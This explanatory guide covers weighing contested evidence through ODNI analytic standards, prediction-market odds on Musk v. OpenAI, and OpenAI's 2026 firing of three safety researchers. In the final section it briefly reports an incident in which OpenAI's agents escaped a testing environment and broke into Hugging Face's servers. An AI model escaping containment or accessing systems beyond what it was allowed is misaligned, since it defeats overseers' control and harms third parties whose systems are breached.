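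Newsrooms should publish the full text where they can, though a complete file can expose the person who leaked it. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed US officials a copy of a classified report. Investigators saw creases suggesting that someone had printed it, and found that only six people had done so. They soon arrested one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner. A newsroom can avoid this by retyping the text, and it should then tell readers what it left out and why.

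### Intelligence analysts

US intelligence agencies have written rules for judging material from people who may want to deceive them. Some of the rules were a response to the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University lists among estimates that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check how analysts express uncertainty, and Directive 203 put this into practice in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

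ODNI tells analysts to describe what affects a source's credibility, including its access, motivation and possible bias, the age and completeness of the information, and whether someone may be hiding things or deceiving the analysts. It also encourages them to summarize the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses and identify which sources matter most to the conclusion. For Company A, an analyst would write that nearly everything depends on one memo that an opponent selected.

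Analysts must also use fixed terms for probability. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, "likely" 55% to 80% and "very likely" 80% to 95%. On this scale, the claim about Company A is unlikely if the lawyers searched 100 documents and likely if they searched 10. An analyst who writes only "unlikely" leaves out the assumption that they searched 100. ODNI requires analysts to state an assumption when a judgment depends on it, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name developments that would change the judgment.

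These rules separate confidence from probability. Confidence is close to Keynes's weight, and it depends on how much good material the analyst has and how well they understand the subject. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse "low confidence" with "low probability." An analyst could write that Company A's managers are unlikely to have decided by March to end the contract, then add in a second sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because 99 of the 100 documents are confidential.

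ODNI also warns against avoiding a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an analyst who gives no verdict needs a better reason than caution. The analyst should name the missing record and explain how its possible contents would change the answer.

Analysts must also work from original sources. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, quotes the companion directive on sourcing, under which analysts cite "the most original source" that presents the information in usable form. Tom's Hardware dropped the word "not" from Brockman's line about how to "get there". Anyone quoting the line directly from OpenAI's extract would have kept it.

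### Forecasters

Forecasters usually have to predict who will win, because a court will settle that but may never settle what happened. The chance that a plaintiff wins can be very different from the chance that his accusation is true. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 50% likely that Musk's co-founders deceived him, and 60% likely that a jury will find he sued in time. Suppose also that, if the jury finds he sued in time, he has a 70% chance of winning if they deceived him and a 15% chance if they did not. His overall chance of winning is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.15), or about 26%. If the forecaster raises the chance of deception from 50% to 80%, his chance of winning rises only to 35%. A low market price is therefore compatible with a strong belief that the accusation is true.

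Some forecasts of *Musk v. OpenAI* also depended on timing. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, *In Musk v. Altman, will a federal court issue any relief* (Oiram18, 2024) covered only money or a court order granted to Musk before 4 April 2026. At one point forecasters there put the chance at 10.6%. The trial began more than three weeks after that deadline, so even a win for Musk might have come too late to count.

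Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, opened a market on the lawsuit on 14 January 2026, according to Octagon AI, which tracks such markets. Gairola (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Brags As Kalshi Bettors Boost His Chances In High-Stakes Trial* that Musk's chance of winning was 36% when he asked Kalshi about it on X that day, 41% a few hours later and about 64% by the evening. Brockman's journal may not explain the rise, because the market was less than a day old and Musk had just shared its price with his followers, some of whom may have bet on him.

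It is also hard to tell how OpenAI's reply of 16 January affected the price. Capital Brief's *Is Elon Musk winning his court fight over OpenAI?* gives a January price of 67.3% but not the day. Crowdfund Insider gives 57% in an article that mentions the reply, so that price dates from 16 January or later. The headline calls it a surge, but the price was higher on the market's first evening. Traders may have reconsidered after reading the longer extracts, but prices in a new market with few bets also move for no particular reason.

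Prices moved more clearly during the trial. Briefs.co's *Musk's Odds Of Beating OpenAI Just Dropped 20 Points On Kalshi* (2026) puts the price of a Musk win at 60% on 28 April, the day he began testifying. Gallagher, writing on Kalshi's own news site, reported that it fell about eight points within a few hours that afternoon, to 53.5%. Briefs.co puts it at about 34% on 2 May, two days after Musk finished testifying, and at 40% the following Wednesday. On 15 May, the day after closing arguments, the price dropped from 31% to 18%, according to Octagon AI. Orrery's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* (2026) shows 25% on the rival exchange Polymarket in the early hours of 18 May, the day of the verdict.

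The biggest price falls that can be dated followed Musk's testimony and the closing arguments, and the effect of any document release can't be isolated. Explanations of these moves are mostly guesses. Briefs.co suggests that traders began to doubt Musk after a filing revealed that he had texted Brockman about a settlement. If so, they were reacting to something the jurors never saw. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, thought that traders were following press coverage of the trial. If he is right, a forecaster who adjusts for both the coverage and the price is counting the same articles twice.

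The wording of a prediction market contract matters as much as its price. Under Polymarket's rules, which Orrery reprints, the market would pay out on "No" if the parties settled without disclosing who paid whom, or if the case ended without a ruling on its substance. A settlement with a disclosed payment to Musk would count as a win for him, even if nobody had decided whether he was right. A price of 25% for "Yes" is therefore a forecast of the chance that the case ends in a way these rules count as a win for Musk.

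Manifold's *Outcome of Musk v OpenAI?* divided the possible outcomes more finely. In early May its users, who bet with play money, gave 39% to a full defence win, 32% to some kind of win for Musk, 24% to a settlement, and 4% to a mistrial, dismissal or other procedural ending. The question defined a full defence win as a finding of no liability on either claim, and a procedural ending as one without a decision on the merits. The actual verdict, that Musk had sued too late, fits the procedural description at least as well as it fits a defence win. So the 39% was not simply the chance that the jury would believe OpenAI.

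Forecasters must give a single number even when an analyst would give a range. Suppose a forecaster thinks Company A's archive is equally likely to hold 10 documents, which implies a probability of 58%, or 100 documents, which implies 31%. The forecaster should report 38% rather than the average of 45%. At an innocent company, a search of 100 documents turns up a damaging memo far more often than a search of 10, so the memo makes the larger archive more likely. The forecaster should combine the two archive sizes the same way as two possible disclosure rules.

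### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and both sides have since given their accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives the order of events. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI replied on X the next day.

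OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and called this a breach of trust. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. OpenAI also answered the letter in an internal memo, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. If the full memo comes out, it may be better evidence than the post on X, because OpenAI's staff know the company's rules and would notice a false description of them.

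Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that they kept to "the working norms of the time" and were not the source of a leak to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Chan, Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

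The dispute involves at least two claims, that the researchers broke a written policy and that OpenAI dismissed them for that reason. Both sides could be partly right. A company can enforce a real rule against people it wants gone for other reasons, and employees can break a written rule that their whole team ignored.

The press coverage amounts to two sources, OpenAI and the researchers, however many outlets carried it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) is the same Associated Press story that Chan wrote, and the other reports draw mainly on OpenAI's statements and the researchers' letter and posts. Each researcher knows first-hand what OpenAI told them, but their joint letter counts as only one account of what the policies allowed.

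OpenAI's silence about the details is weak evidence that its file on the investigation doesn't support the dismissals. It almost certainly has a file (say 95% probability), but employers rarely publish evidence against people they have dismissed, even when the evidence is good. If nine in ten would keep good evidence private, the formula for silence gives a ratio of 1.1 for the claim that the file doesn't support the dismissals. The researchers may also be withholding details, since they could owe OpenAI confidentiality about the disputed messages.

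OpenAI's word "clear" is easier to check than claims about motives. The researchers had complained of "unclear rules" the day before, and a dated copy of the policy would show who was right. The table lists this and other records that would help show which account is accurate.

| Record | More likely if OpenAI's account is right | More likely if the researchers' account is right |
|---|---|---|
| The policy on outside evaluators, with its revision dates | It banned what they shared before they shared it | It was vague, or OpenAI tightened it afterwards |
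| What the three sent to METR and others | Material outside the agreed scope | Material within the scope, or with the sensitive parts removed |
| Messages from their managers | Warnings, or no sign that managers knew | Approval, or instructions to share |
| The start of the investigation | A report of mishandled information | A complaint about their views or about METR's findings |
| Colleagues who shared similar material | OpenAI disciplined them too | They kept their jobs without a warning |

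No outsider has seen any of these records, so an analyst should give no verdict yet. A single record might not settle the question either. A clear policy, for example, would show that the three had broken a rule but not why OpenAI enforced it against them. The best evidence on that is how OpenAI treated their colleagues. OpenAI is not the only possible source, because METR has whatever Korbak sent it. METR depends on AI companies for access and might hesitate to publish his messages, but it could confirm whether they went beyond what OpenAI had agreed to share.
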